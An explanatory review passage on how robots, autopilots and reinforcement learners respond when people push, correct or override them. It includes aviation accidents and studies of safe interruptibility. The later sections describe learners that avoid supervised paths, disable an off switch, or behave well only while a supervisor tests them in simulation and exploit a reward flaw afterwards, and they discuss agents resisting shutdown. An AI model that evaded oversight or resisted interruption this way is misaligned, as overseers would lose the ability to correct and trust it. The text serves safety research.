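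The first spring has a force limit, which the user can set between 5 and 15 N. If the limit is 10 N, the arm pulls back harder the farther a person moves it from its path, until the force reaches 10 N. The person can then keep moving the arm without pulling any harder. On the real robot, the force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N.

Chen and colleagues change the target that the policy observes and keep the recorded motion as it is. Suppose the hand in the recording is 50 cm in front of the robot, the simulator pushes the robot's hand forward with 10 N, and the desired compliance is 2 cm per newton. The policy receives a target 30 cm in front of the robot but is rewarded for putting the hand at 50 cm. Over many such examples, the policy learns to let a push carry the hand past the target by the desired amount. This method needs no new motion data, and the robot can still run and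 dance.

In a test of this result, two real robots tried to pick up large objects together, with 20 attempts per policy. They succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with *CHIP*, 40 percent with a policy trained without forces, and 5 percent with a policy trained with forces but unable to vary its stiffness. With this last policy, the robots pushed so hard from both sides that the object became unstable as soon as they touched it.

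Li and colleagues tried the released *SoftMimic* and *GentleHumanoid* policies in their own motion-tracking tests. Under constant pulls, *SoftMimic* moved 21.69 cm, further than the team's own yielding policy, and *GentleHumanoid* moved 13.42 cm. Both completed fewer trials, about 91 and 95 percent respectively. These policies had different training data and goals, so this comparison is less informative than the one among the three matched policies.

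All of these experiments used the G1, which weighs about 35 kg. *CompliantWBC* (Do, Trinh et al., 2026) trained a 70 kg humanoid to yield, applying forces to its pelvis as well as its arms so that its legs would also learn to yield.

In several of these systems, an operator sets how far the robot yields when someone else pushes it. In *CHIP*, a remote operator can make the hands stiff to open a spring-loaded door and soft again to carry a box. Luo and colleagues let an operator choose how the robot's whole body responds. Under simulated forces of 5 to 30 N, the body drifted 0.31 m in the resisting mode and 1.78 m in the softest mode. Whether someone can guide the robot by hand may therefore depend on a setting that another person chose earlier.

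The division between resisting and complying also leaves out the third possible response, updating the task.

### Learning from people who try to interfere

The forces in these training methods all came from a simulator. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) used people instead. Their 25 participants watched a simulated Baxter robot pick up an object, then pressed a key to pull the object in one of six directions with a fixed force. The researchers told them to make the robot fail as often as possible, and did not mention that it was learning from them. Each participant worked with one of five objects for about ten minutes.

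The robot used a camera image to choose where to grasp the object and at what angle. Its network learned from each grasp's score, which was 1 if the robot kept hold of the object, 0 if it failed to pick it up, and in between if the participant pulled it away. The robot could learn to choose a grasp that was harder to break, but it could not learn to grip harder.

For comparison, one robot learned without any adversary, and another learned against a simulated adversary that also learned which pulls worked. Duan and colleagues then tested each robot in 50 attempts with pulls in random directions. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot picked up the object and still held it after the pull. The last column gives the range across the five participants who worked with each object.

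| Object | No adversary | Simulated adversary | Human adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4 | 38 | 40 |
| T-shape | 34 | 54 | 28–62 |
| Half-nut | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Round nut | 40 | 50 | 40–54 |
| Stick | 18 | 54 | 62–84 |

Human training helped most with the stick, partly because the robots picked it up more often. The robot trained without an adversary picked up the stick in half of its attempts, while the robots trained with human adversaries did so in 90 to 100 percent. After picking it up, the robot trained without an adversary kept hold of it 36 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 84 percent for the others. The half-nut has curved edges that are easy to hold securely. The robot trained without an adversary found these edges on its own, and human training brought no improvement.

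Across all the objects, training with a human adversary did significantly better than training without any adversary, but there was no significant difference between human and simulated adversaries. Duan and colleagues had expected human adversaries to work better than simulated ones because people can see how an object is likely to slip. That knowledge mattered for the stick, which often came loose only when pulled lengthwise, but it mattered little for the bottle, because a pull in almost any direction would dislodge it from a poor grasp.

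Some participants also did not keep to their assigned role. One of them noticed that the robot was struggling with certain pulls and stopped using them, apparently to help it. The score recorded only whether the object stayed in the gripper, so this help counted the same as a better grasp in the robot's training.

The study shows that people can supply the disturbances for adversarial training, but not that the trained robots would resist a new person, because a script chose the pulls in the final test. The researchers also note that the keyboard restricted what people could do, and that someone standing next to a real robot might interfere quite differently.

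### Pulls that were not corrections

People touched the real robots in some of this work. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman pushed and dragged their G1 while it replayed recorded movements, and it kept or regained its balance. Li and colleagues pulled their yielding G1 by the wrist as it walked. It raised its arm when pulled gently and stepped sideways when pulled harder. When its wrist was stuck in place, it turned and walked around its own hand.

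None of these tests involved a person trying to correct a robot's mistake. The testers wanted to see how the robot would respond to a force, and the participants in the grasping study wanted it to fail. A person making a correction might push more gently than a tester, give up sooner, or change their approach when the robot resisted. The stiffness measurements suggest that a force-trained robot would often be harder to correct by hand, but no one in these studies measured whether people could correct one.

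Other researchers study people who correct robots, but use methods that don't require the person to overpower the policy. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the policy, then guides the arm by hand. The system also resets the arm's reference to its current position, so the arm doesn't pull towards an old target. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses shared control, and its study had 14 people with little or no experience of robot arms correct a learned policy. The study varied the task and the method of intervening, but not whether the policy had been trained to resist forces.

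Even when a policy yields easily to a force, it has not been corrected. After a constant pull ended, the yielding policy of Li and colleagues strayed from its recorded movement by 0.19 mm more than it did in runs without a pull, compared with 0.58 mm for the ordinary policy. Both differences are tiny, but the policy that was easiest to move also returned most accurately to its original task.

Suppose the recorded movement would sweep a glass off a table. The recording keeps advancing while a person holds the robot's arm, so the person can save the glass by holding on until that part of the movement has passed. The next time the robot performs the movement, its arm will still sweep across the table.

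A walking robot likewise keeps its velocity command while someone pulls it. If a person draws it back from the wrong doorway and lets go, it will walk towards the same doorway again. Turning it around before letting go would make it walk away instead, because the command is relative to the direction the robot is facing. But a navigation system steering it towards the doorway would turn it back.

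## Have automatic controllers fought their operators in service?

Automatic controllers have counteracted airline pilots' attempts to correct them in flight. One such conflict led to the crash of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. The pilots were trying to land while the autopilot was in a mode for climbing away from the runway. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

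In *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5*, Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. The automatic flight system had worked as Airbus designed it. When the investigators simulated the system with data from the flight recorder, the simulated tail moved much as the real one had.

### The last 100 seconds of Flight 140

The elevators and the horizontal stabilizer, both on an airliner's tail, control its pitch, which is how far the nose points up or down. The elevators respond quickly when the pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. The stabilizer, to which the elevators attach, moves more slowly and sets the trim, the pitch that the aircraft tends to hold when nobody is pushing or pulling the wheel. On this aircraft the stabilizer and elevators together had about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving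 the stabilizer one degree had much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. The go lever selects go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The engines gained thrust and the aircraft leveled off above its descent path. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it stayed on. One of the pilots then engaged both autopilots, perhaps to help get back to the descent path, but the investigators could not determine which pilot did so.

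| Seconds after the go lever | Pilots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever | Thrust rises at about 1,070 feet |
| 13 | One pilot engages the autopilots while the first officer pushes the wheel forward | Autopilots start in go-around mode |
| 15 | First officer apparently presses the trim switch, with no effect | Stabilizer starts to move from 5.3° nose-up |
| 32 | First officer is still pushing | Stabilizer reaches 12.3° nose-up |
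| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabilizer stays at 12.3° |
| 52 | First officer has eased his push slightly | Automatic stall protection raises the thrust |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | Descent turns into a climb |
| 66 | Captain adds thrust to abandon the landing | Climb steepens |
| 81 | Captain is still pushing the wheel forward | Nose points 53° above the horizon |
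| 100 | | Aircraft hits the ground |

The first officer controlled the elevators throughout because the autopilot's actuator disconnects from them if a pilot pushes hard enough. This override leaves the stabilizer under the autopilot's control, however, and the autopilot used the stabilizer to try to bring the aircraft back to the go-around path.

In control terms, the reference was a climb and the first officer's push was a disturbance. The stabilizer's movement resembled integral action because it opposed the push more strongly the longer the push held the aircraft off the reference. The control law for this mode did not account for why the first officer was pushing.

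At first, the elevators could overcome the effect of the stabilizer. The aircraft began to descend 21 seconds after the go lever was triggered, and the pilots brought it close to its proper path. But the stabilizer's effect soon exceeded that of the elevators, and the nose began to rise again. When the first officer disconnected the autopilots, he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

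Disconnecting the autopilots on Flight 140 stopped them from opposing the pilots further but left the stabilizer where they had moved it. The sliding arm's integral unwinds after a person lets go because the controller is still running. On Flight 140, a pilot had to move the stabilizer back, and neither pilot seems to have known how far it had moved. It stayed at 12.3° for another 22 seconds. The added thrust then pushed the nose up further, and the aircraft stalled.

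The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) wrote in a letter during the Japanese investigation that the stabilizer moved from 5.27° to 12.8°. The final Japanese report repeatedly gives the second angle as 12.3°, which is probably the better figure. In both accounts, the stabilizer moved for about 18 seconds and reached its nose-up limit.

### When would a push have released the autopilot?

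In other circumstances, the same push could have turned the autopilot off. According to the NTSB, a force of about 33 pounds (150 N) on the control column disconnected it above 1,500 feet, but no amount of force did so below that height in land or go-around mode. The Japanese investigators describe the exemption by mode rather than height, but both descriptions cover Flight 140.

Pressing the trim switches on the control wheel likewise disconnected the autopilot in most modes. In land and go-around modes, the switches neither disconnected it nor moved the stabilizer, so the first officer's attempts to trim had no effect. He could still have used the disconnect button at any time.

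An exemption near the ground makes some sense, since an accidental bump should not end an automatic landing. But it also meant the autopilot could work against a deliberate push at a height where the pilots had little time to find out why.

An Interflug Airbus A310 had run into the same problem near Moscow on February 11, 1991, though nobody died. Air traffic controllers told the crew to go around when the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network. According to the NTSB's letter, the crew apparently did not realize that they were resisting the autopilot, which was moving the stabilizer against their elevator commands. The aircraft pitched up sharply and climbed past 1,500 feet, where the autopilot disconnected. But the crew didn't know the stabilizer's position, and the aircraft pitched up twice more, nearly stalling each time, before they regained control.

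Moscow was the third such incident. The first, in 1985, led Airbus to introduce the 15-kilogram (33-pound) disconnect, with exemptions for go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. The second involved another A300 in go-around mode, at Helsinki in 1989. On June 24, 1993, Airbus issued a bulletin with a modification that narrowed the exemption.

| Situation on the A300-600 | Effect of pushing the column with more than 33 pounds |
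|---|---|
| Above 1,500 feet | Autopilot disconnects |
| Go-around mode at 1,000 feet, before the 1993 modification | Pilot controls the elevators, autopilot keeps moving the stabilizer |
| Go-around mode at 1,000 feet, after the modification | Autopilot disconnects |
| Go-around mode below 400 feet, after the modification | Pilot controls the elevators, autopilot keeps moving the stabilizer |

### Why Flight 140 lacked the modification

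Airbus had classed the modification as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that China Airlines received the bulletin on July 29, 1993, although Flight International reported a claim by Taiwan's aviation authority that Airbus had failed to notify its customers. The airline judged that the work was not urgent and planned to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, but none went for repair before the accident.

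The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous trim. It criticized Airbus for taking years to respond to the earlier incidents and for not explaining them properly to airlines. It also criticized the French authorities for not making the change compulsory sooner. They made it compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later allowed 60 days.

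The NTSB thought the modification did not go far enough, because below 400 feet a pilot's push could still drive the stabilizer to its limit before landing. It recommended a disconnect that would work at any height and in any mode, an alert whenever the stabilizer was moving, and training on the danger of pushing against the autopilot. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also called for a safe way to take over by force at any height, and asked Airbus to consider preventing the stabilizer from increasingly counteracting the pilot during a long override.

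The original design had included this alert, a sound known as the "whooler" that warned pilots that the stabilizer was moving, whether they or the autopilot had moved it. British regulators wanted it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. A trim wheel beside the pilots still turned, but the cockpit was dark and the wheel was outside their normal view.

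In its letter, the NTSB contrasted the Airbus system with those of Boeing and Douglas, whose autopilots had several ways to disconnect at any height and in any mode. These disconnect methods did not prevent every conflict. In 1999 the NTSB linked two upsets on the MD-11, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, to manual inputs made while the autopilot was on. One of them, near Nagoya in 1997, injured 13 people. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes a 1999 business jet accident that killed seven passengers. Part of the jet's pitch controls had failed, and the upset began when the pilot pulled on the yoke before disconnecting the autopilot.

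### How much was the crew's fault?

The Japanese commission listed twelve causal factors for Flight 140, and seven of them concern what the pilots did or understood. The pilots tried to change the autopilot's reference as well as overpower it. The captain pointed out twice more that go-around mode was still on, and the first officer seems to have pressed the button for land mode. That button could not cancel go-around mode unless a pilot had first selected other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance.

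The first officer did not tell the captain how hard it was to push the wheel, and the captain took over late. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that pushing against them was safe. He had flown Boeing 747s, and the A300 itself allowed pilots to help the autopilot by hand while it was joining the approach path.

The flight manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but it also presented the override as protection against a misbehaving autopilot. The commission thought pilots could find this contradictory. The manual seems to give a pilot who believes the autopilot is doing the wrong thing a reason to override it.

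Training had not resolved this. After the Moscow incident, an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around was added to the instructors' check sheet for one simulator course. The first officer's record lists the exercise as complete, but investigators could not establish what he had practiced. The captain's check sheet, from another simulator, did not include the exercise. French and Taiwanese sources told the commission that the captain's simulator did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

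Better training or a different disconnect rule might have saved the flight. The commission doubted that routine training could fully prepare crews for such an emergency and asked for a design that accounted for how people think under stress.

### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The automatic controller on Flight 140 had accurate sensors but followed the wrong reference. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a false measurement triggered an automatic function while the pilots were flying by hand. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

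The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains the function, which Boeing called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. It moved the stabilizer back after the angle had fallen far enough.

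The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. When that sensor is accurate, lowering the nose brings the measured angle below the threshold and MCAS stops. If the sensor reads far too high, the measurement may stay above the threshold even when the nose is too low. This fault is like shifting the scale that the sliding arm's position sensor reads, which makes the arm hold the wrong position.

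The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the accident had this problem and landed safely. The first officer found the control column heavy and used the electric trim switches to raise the nose. A few seconds after he stopped, the stabilizer began trimming nose-down again. After this happened three times, the captain used the cutout switches, which remove power from the stabilizer's trim motor. Minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. The captain did not tell the engineer there that he had used the cutout switches.

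The pilots could temporarily override MCAS with electric trim. AirInsight reproduces a KNKT finding that the pilots' nose-up trim commands also reset MCAS, so each correction ended one activation but allowed another if the false sensor reading continued. On Flight 140, the pilot's push produced the error that the autopilot was correcting. MCAS, by contrast, was responding to the sensor and would have lowered the nose even if the pilots had done nothing.

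Pulling back on the column was not a reliable remedy either. The 737's controls normally prevent the stabilizer from trimming nose-down while a pilot pulls back, but Boeing had to modify this protection to add MCAS.

KNKT's summary of the early Ethiopian findings describes a similar pattern. One sensor read 74.5° while the other read 15.3°. The automatic system commanded nose-down trim four times, and the crew countered with electric trim. They also used the cutout switches, but then found that manual trim was not working. Cutting the power can stop a controller from making an error worse, but someone still has to correct the error that remains.

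In the Lion Air case, KNKT found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to repeated MCAS activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not told them MCAS existed. Their aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

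Investigators disagreed more about the Ethiopian crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reprints the conclusion of Ethiopia's investigators, who blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and the false sensor reading that triggered them. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. Even if the crew could have recovered, a single broken sensor meant they had to correct MCAS repeatedly.

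### Drivers and lane-keeping systems

A lane-keeping system and a driver turn the same steering wheel, so a designer could treat the driver's torque as another disturbance, like a crosswind. *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* (2024) partly takes this approach. Its controller holds the steering at a commanded angle and has to remain robust when the driver's arms add inertia to the wheel. The design accounts for this physical effect, but not for a driver's decision to steer somewhere else.

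*Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree* (Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues, 2020) models the driver separately from side wind. It adds a term for the driver's activity to the vehicle model, and the amount of assistance depends on that term. The controller treats side wind as a disturbance to reject. The paper tests the design in simulation.

*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) reports a direct conflict. In some trials, the assistance torque rose against drivers as they began to change lanes, because the system was still steering for the old lane. One version of the system switches its target to the new lane, and its torque then helps the driver. In the terms used for the coffee-carrying arm, it updates its task. However, the torque changed sharply at the switch, and the sudden new target is a problem if the driver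 decides to stay in the old lane. A version that adjusted the strength of the assistance made the change smoother.

*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes another simulated design, in which the automation yields when the driver's arm provides enough stiffness and damping to steer well. A firm grip is easier to detect than the driver's intention, but a driver might also grip firmly out of fright.

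Cars on the market often rely on a simpler safeguard. *OpenLKA* (2025), a study of lane-keeping systems in production vehicles, notes that many manufacturers limit the steering torque, partly to avoid startling the driver. Such systems assist the driver's steering rather than override it, so a driver can overpower them without having to find the right mode. But the limited torque may be too weak for a sharp curve. In one recorded turn, the car deviated from its lane position by more than 1.2 meters.

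## What does a learner do when a person overrides its actions?

A driver who overpowers a lane-keeping system is still working against its torque. In an override, another command reaches the motor instead of the controller's, so the two no longer oppose each other. The controller keeps running, and its behavior when it regains control of the motor depends on whether it received any information about the command that replaced its own. Missing that information matters more for a learning algorithm, which can carry the effect of an override into every later attempt.

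### Windup during an override

Suppose the sliding arm with its integrator has a switch that lets a technician disconnect the controller from the motor and connect a joystick instead. The technician quickly moves the arm 5 cm from its target and leaves it there for three seconds. Keeping it there takes no force, because only friction acts on the arm, and friction is zero when the arm is at rest. The controller still measures the position and computes its command, which grows from −20 N to −140 N over the three seconds, as it did when someone held the arm there by hand. The technician feels none of this force because the command doesn't reach the motor.

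When the technician flips the switch back, the motor applies the whole 140 N at once, if it can produce that much. A quarter of a second later, the arm is 28 cm past its target. It takes about a second and a half in all to get back to within a centimeter of it. This is the same windup as in the car on the steep hill, except that a person, rather than a throttle at its limit, broke the loop.

The remedy for a motor at its limit also works here, as long as the controller receives a measurement of the force that the motor actually applied, u′. If I is the integral's share of the command, so that u = −400x + I, the new rule is

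dI/dt = −800x + k(u′ − u)

While the controller is driving the arm, u′ equals u and the extra term is zero. During the override, the extra term pulls the controller's command towards the applied force. With k at 20 per second, the command settles at −2 N within a quarter of a second and stays there however long the technician waits. After the switch, the arm returns without overshooting and is within 5 mm of its target in about a second. Engineers call this method anti-windup when they use it to keep the integral from growing, and bumpless transfer when they use it to switch smoothly from manual to automatic control.

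With bumpless transfer, the arm still returns to its old target, only more gently. If the technician moved it because that target was wrong, the system also has to reset the reference, as *PAKT* does.

### Overrides as modified actions

Langlois and Everitt wanted to predict how overrides affect a policy that is still learning. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states s, actions a, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π chooses each action with probability π(a | s), and in this model the chosen action is always the one that happens.

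Their modified-action Markov decision process drops that assumption by adding one more function,

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a happens in state s when the policy is π. Without interference, this is just π(a | s). If a supervisor replaces half of all commands with a stop, it is half of π(a | s) for every action, plus an extra one half for stopping. The action-replacement training of Tessler and colleagues has the same form, with an adversary in the supervisor's place.

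P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action the policy chose. It could describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets the robot move only if satisfied. It also covers changes that nobody intends as supervision, such as a damaged motor or the errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit on smaller hardware.

Unlike an override, a shove changes the next state without replacing the action. It therefore belongs in P_S with the wind and the ice, and every learning algorithm discussed here would take it into account. Overrides and shoves were equivalent for a fixed controller with no signal that an override was under way, but a learner with a record of the executed action can treat them differently.

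### A doorway with a supervisor

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination either directly through a doorway, for a reward of 10, or by a detour, for a reward of 9. Half the time, when the robot is at the doorway, a supervisor replaces its command to go on with a command to stop, which ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Nobody overrides the robot on the detour. Rewards are not discounted.

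Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the entry for the executed action towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and s′ the new state. When the supervisor steps in, the action that happened was "stop", so the 0 counts against stopping. Every time "go on" happens, it earns 10. The table therefore ends up with 10 for going on and 0 for stopping, and the direct path gets the value of the better of the two, which is 10. The robot takes the direct path, and continues to take it even though it averages only 5.

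Sarsa is closely related to Q-learning, but it uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Langlois and Everitt point out that overrides leave two candidates for that action. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the robot's policy, which is to continue, so the direct path is again worth 10. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened next, which was a stop half the time, so the direct path is worth 5 and the robot takes the detour.

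Evolution strategies, which don't use a table, try many slightly different policies and move towards the ones that collected the most reward. Policies that use the doorway collect an average reward of 5 and those that use the detour collect 9, so the learner comes to prefer the detour.

| Learner | Value of the direct path | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Direct path |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Direct path |
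| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Detour |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | Detour |
| Q-learning with only the intended action recorded | 5 | Detour |

In the last row, the robot's software logs only the command it sent, not the supervisor's. Both the 10s and the 0s then count towards "go on", giving it an estimated value of 5, and even Q-learning avoids the supervisor. Like anti-windup, Q-learning can disregard the override only if it receives the action actually applied.

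Langlois and Everitt proved that, under any modification of the actions, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that would be optimal if nobody interfered, provided that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. Virtual Sarsa therefore ignores overrides even though it is on-policy. This contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore overrides and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa do not.

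Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. If the supervisor stood at the start of the direct path, the 0s would count against "stop" and the robot would take the direct path after all. Langlois and Everitt describe this in terms of two incentives a learner may have. The first is to reach situations with less oversight, and the second is to change its choices or its own structure so that the oversight does not trigger. Evolution strategies have both incentives, empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither. Empirical Sarsa can also fail to settle on any policy, because in some environments its equations have no solution.

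### Safe interruptibility

The doorway resembles an introductory example from Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot an incentive to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to prioritize the boxes outside.

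Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it converges to acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. This definition rules out learning to prevent interruptions or to seek them. A robot might learn to seek them if, for example, being carried indoors earned it more reward. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They then modified Sarsa to make it safely interruptible, using the same update as virtual Sarsa.

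For this to work, the interruption must temporarily change the robot's own policy. Someone presses a button, and the robot follows a different set of instructions, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong intend this only for channels the designers have specified, and do not want just anyone to be able to interrupt the robot. A passerby who drags the robot indoors without using the button changes the state of the world, and Q-learning would lower its estimate of the value of going outside as a result.

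The guarantee also requires the button to fail sometimes, because Q-learning would never collect data on what lies beyond the doorway if the supervisor stopped the robot there every time. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the probability of failure is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to that state. The button would still fail one time in ten on the hundredth visit, and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. Few people would accept that in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability could shrink faster without losing the guarantee.

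They also addressed the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would always resist shutdown because it lowers the agent's expected reward. As a counterexample, they modified an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that its average shortfall from uninterrupted behavior goes to zero over time. No real computer could run this agent, and the result describes only the long run, but it shows that high capability and indifference to interruption are logically compatible.

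Indifference also has a drawback, because the warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and the person has to keep fetching it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written the correct reward function, so an interruption carries no information about the task and the robot loses nothing by ignoring it when it learns. If the person is stopping the robot because its reward is wrong, a safely interruptible learner will stop every time but never learn from being stopped.

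### A supervisor who tests the policy first

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show how much the algorithms can differ. The learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either setting, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Proper completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3.

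Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and it reached the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Attempts to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Attempts to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
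| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started out with that policy but then learned a worse one, because exploiting the flaw earns more reward than completing the task properly when nobody intervenes. Only evolution strategies beat the 1.8 average, by finding a policy that behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards.

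Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite their having the lowest reward. The supervisor catches them repeatedly, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious, whereas the policy from evolution strategies hides it.

### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring modified actions is not always desirable. Langlois and Everitt showed this with two gridworlds (small maps on which an agent moves from square to square) that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed as tests of AI safety.

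In the off-switch gridworld, the agent has to cross a square on its way to the goal, and half the time a supervisor stops it there for the rest of the attempt. A button elsewhere on the map disables the off switch. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, even though it will then sometimes be stopped.

In the whisky gridworld, a bottle lies on the way to the goal. Passing over it earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's own move 90 percent of the time. The designers want the agent to go around the bottle. Langlois and Everitt shrank the original map to four squares by two to make learning easier, and made 80 percent of the random moves lead away from the goal.

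| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | No | No |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm got one gridworld right and the other wrong. The off switch and the whisky both replace the agent's chosen action with another, and an algorithm that accounts for such replacements accounts for both. The result for virtual Sarsa in the off-switch gridworld is slightly less certain than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to keeping the learning rate fixed during training.

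They suggest that the designer decide which replacements count as modified actions and which count as part of the world. Q-learning can then act correctly in both gridworlds. At the off switch, the designer records the executed action, as before. After the agent drinks the whisky, the designer records the action it intended, so the random moves look like the effect of a slippery floor. Q-learning learns to account for such effects, so it would avoid the bottle. This prediction follows from their theory, but their experiments did not test it.

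A designer can reclassify the replacement of an action as part of the world only if the replacement depends on what the policy does in the current state. The supervisor who tests the policy in simulation does not meet this condition, because whether the real task goes ahead depends on how the policy behaves in the simulation.

A more practical difficulty is knowing which kind of replacement has occurred. In a gridworld, the programmer knows because they wrote both kinds. On a real robot, a wheel may stop because a supervisor blocked the command or because the motor is failing, and the robot should learn from the failing motor. If the log records both only as a wheel that didn't turn, the designer can't apply the rule.

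### From tables to neural networks

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. Robots with cameras and dozens of joints encounter too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network to estimate the values. Changing the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. If a supervisor nearly always stops the robot at the doorway, the network has little data about the far side and must extrapolate from other states. Deep Q-learning uses the same kind of update as the table version, so it probably also tends to disregard overrides, but the convergence proof no longer guarantees this.

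The gap is wider for policy-gradient methods, which train many of today's walking robots. These methods make an action more likely if the total reward that followed it was high. In the doorway example, the reward averages 5 after the robot chooses the direct path and 9 after it chooses the detour, so a basic policy-gradient method would learn the detour. Recording the executed action doesn't help here, because nobody overrides the robot when it picks its path. An engineer who wants such a robot to disregard the supervisor has to change how the algorithm calculates the reward that would have followed without the override.

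Orseau and Armstrong warn that throwing away the interrupted attempts to fix the problem is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot only when it is about to hit someone. The remaining attempts all went smoothly, so they make the route look safer than it is.

Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, on one small problem. The problem has three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and a mechanism that changes the learner's choices so that the more probable the policy makes an option, the less often that option happens. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46, because the mechanism nearly always substituted one of the other two. Evolution strategies favored the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better options and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored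 the mechanism nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt left a full account of its behavior to future work. Orseau and Armstrong had also been unsure whether algorithms that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible.

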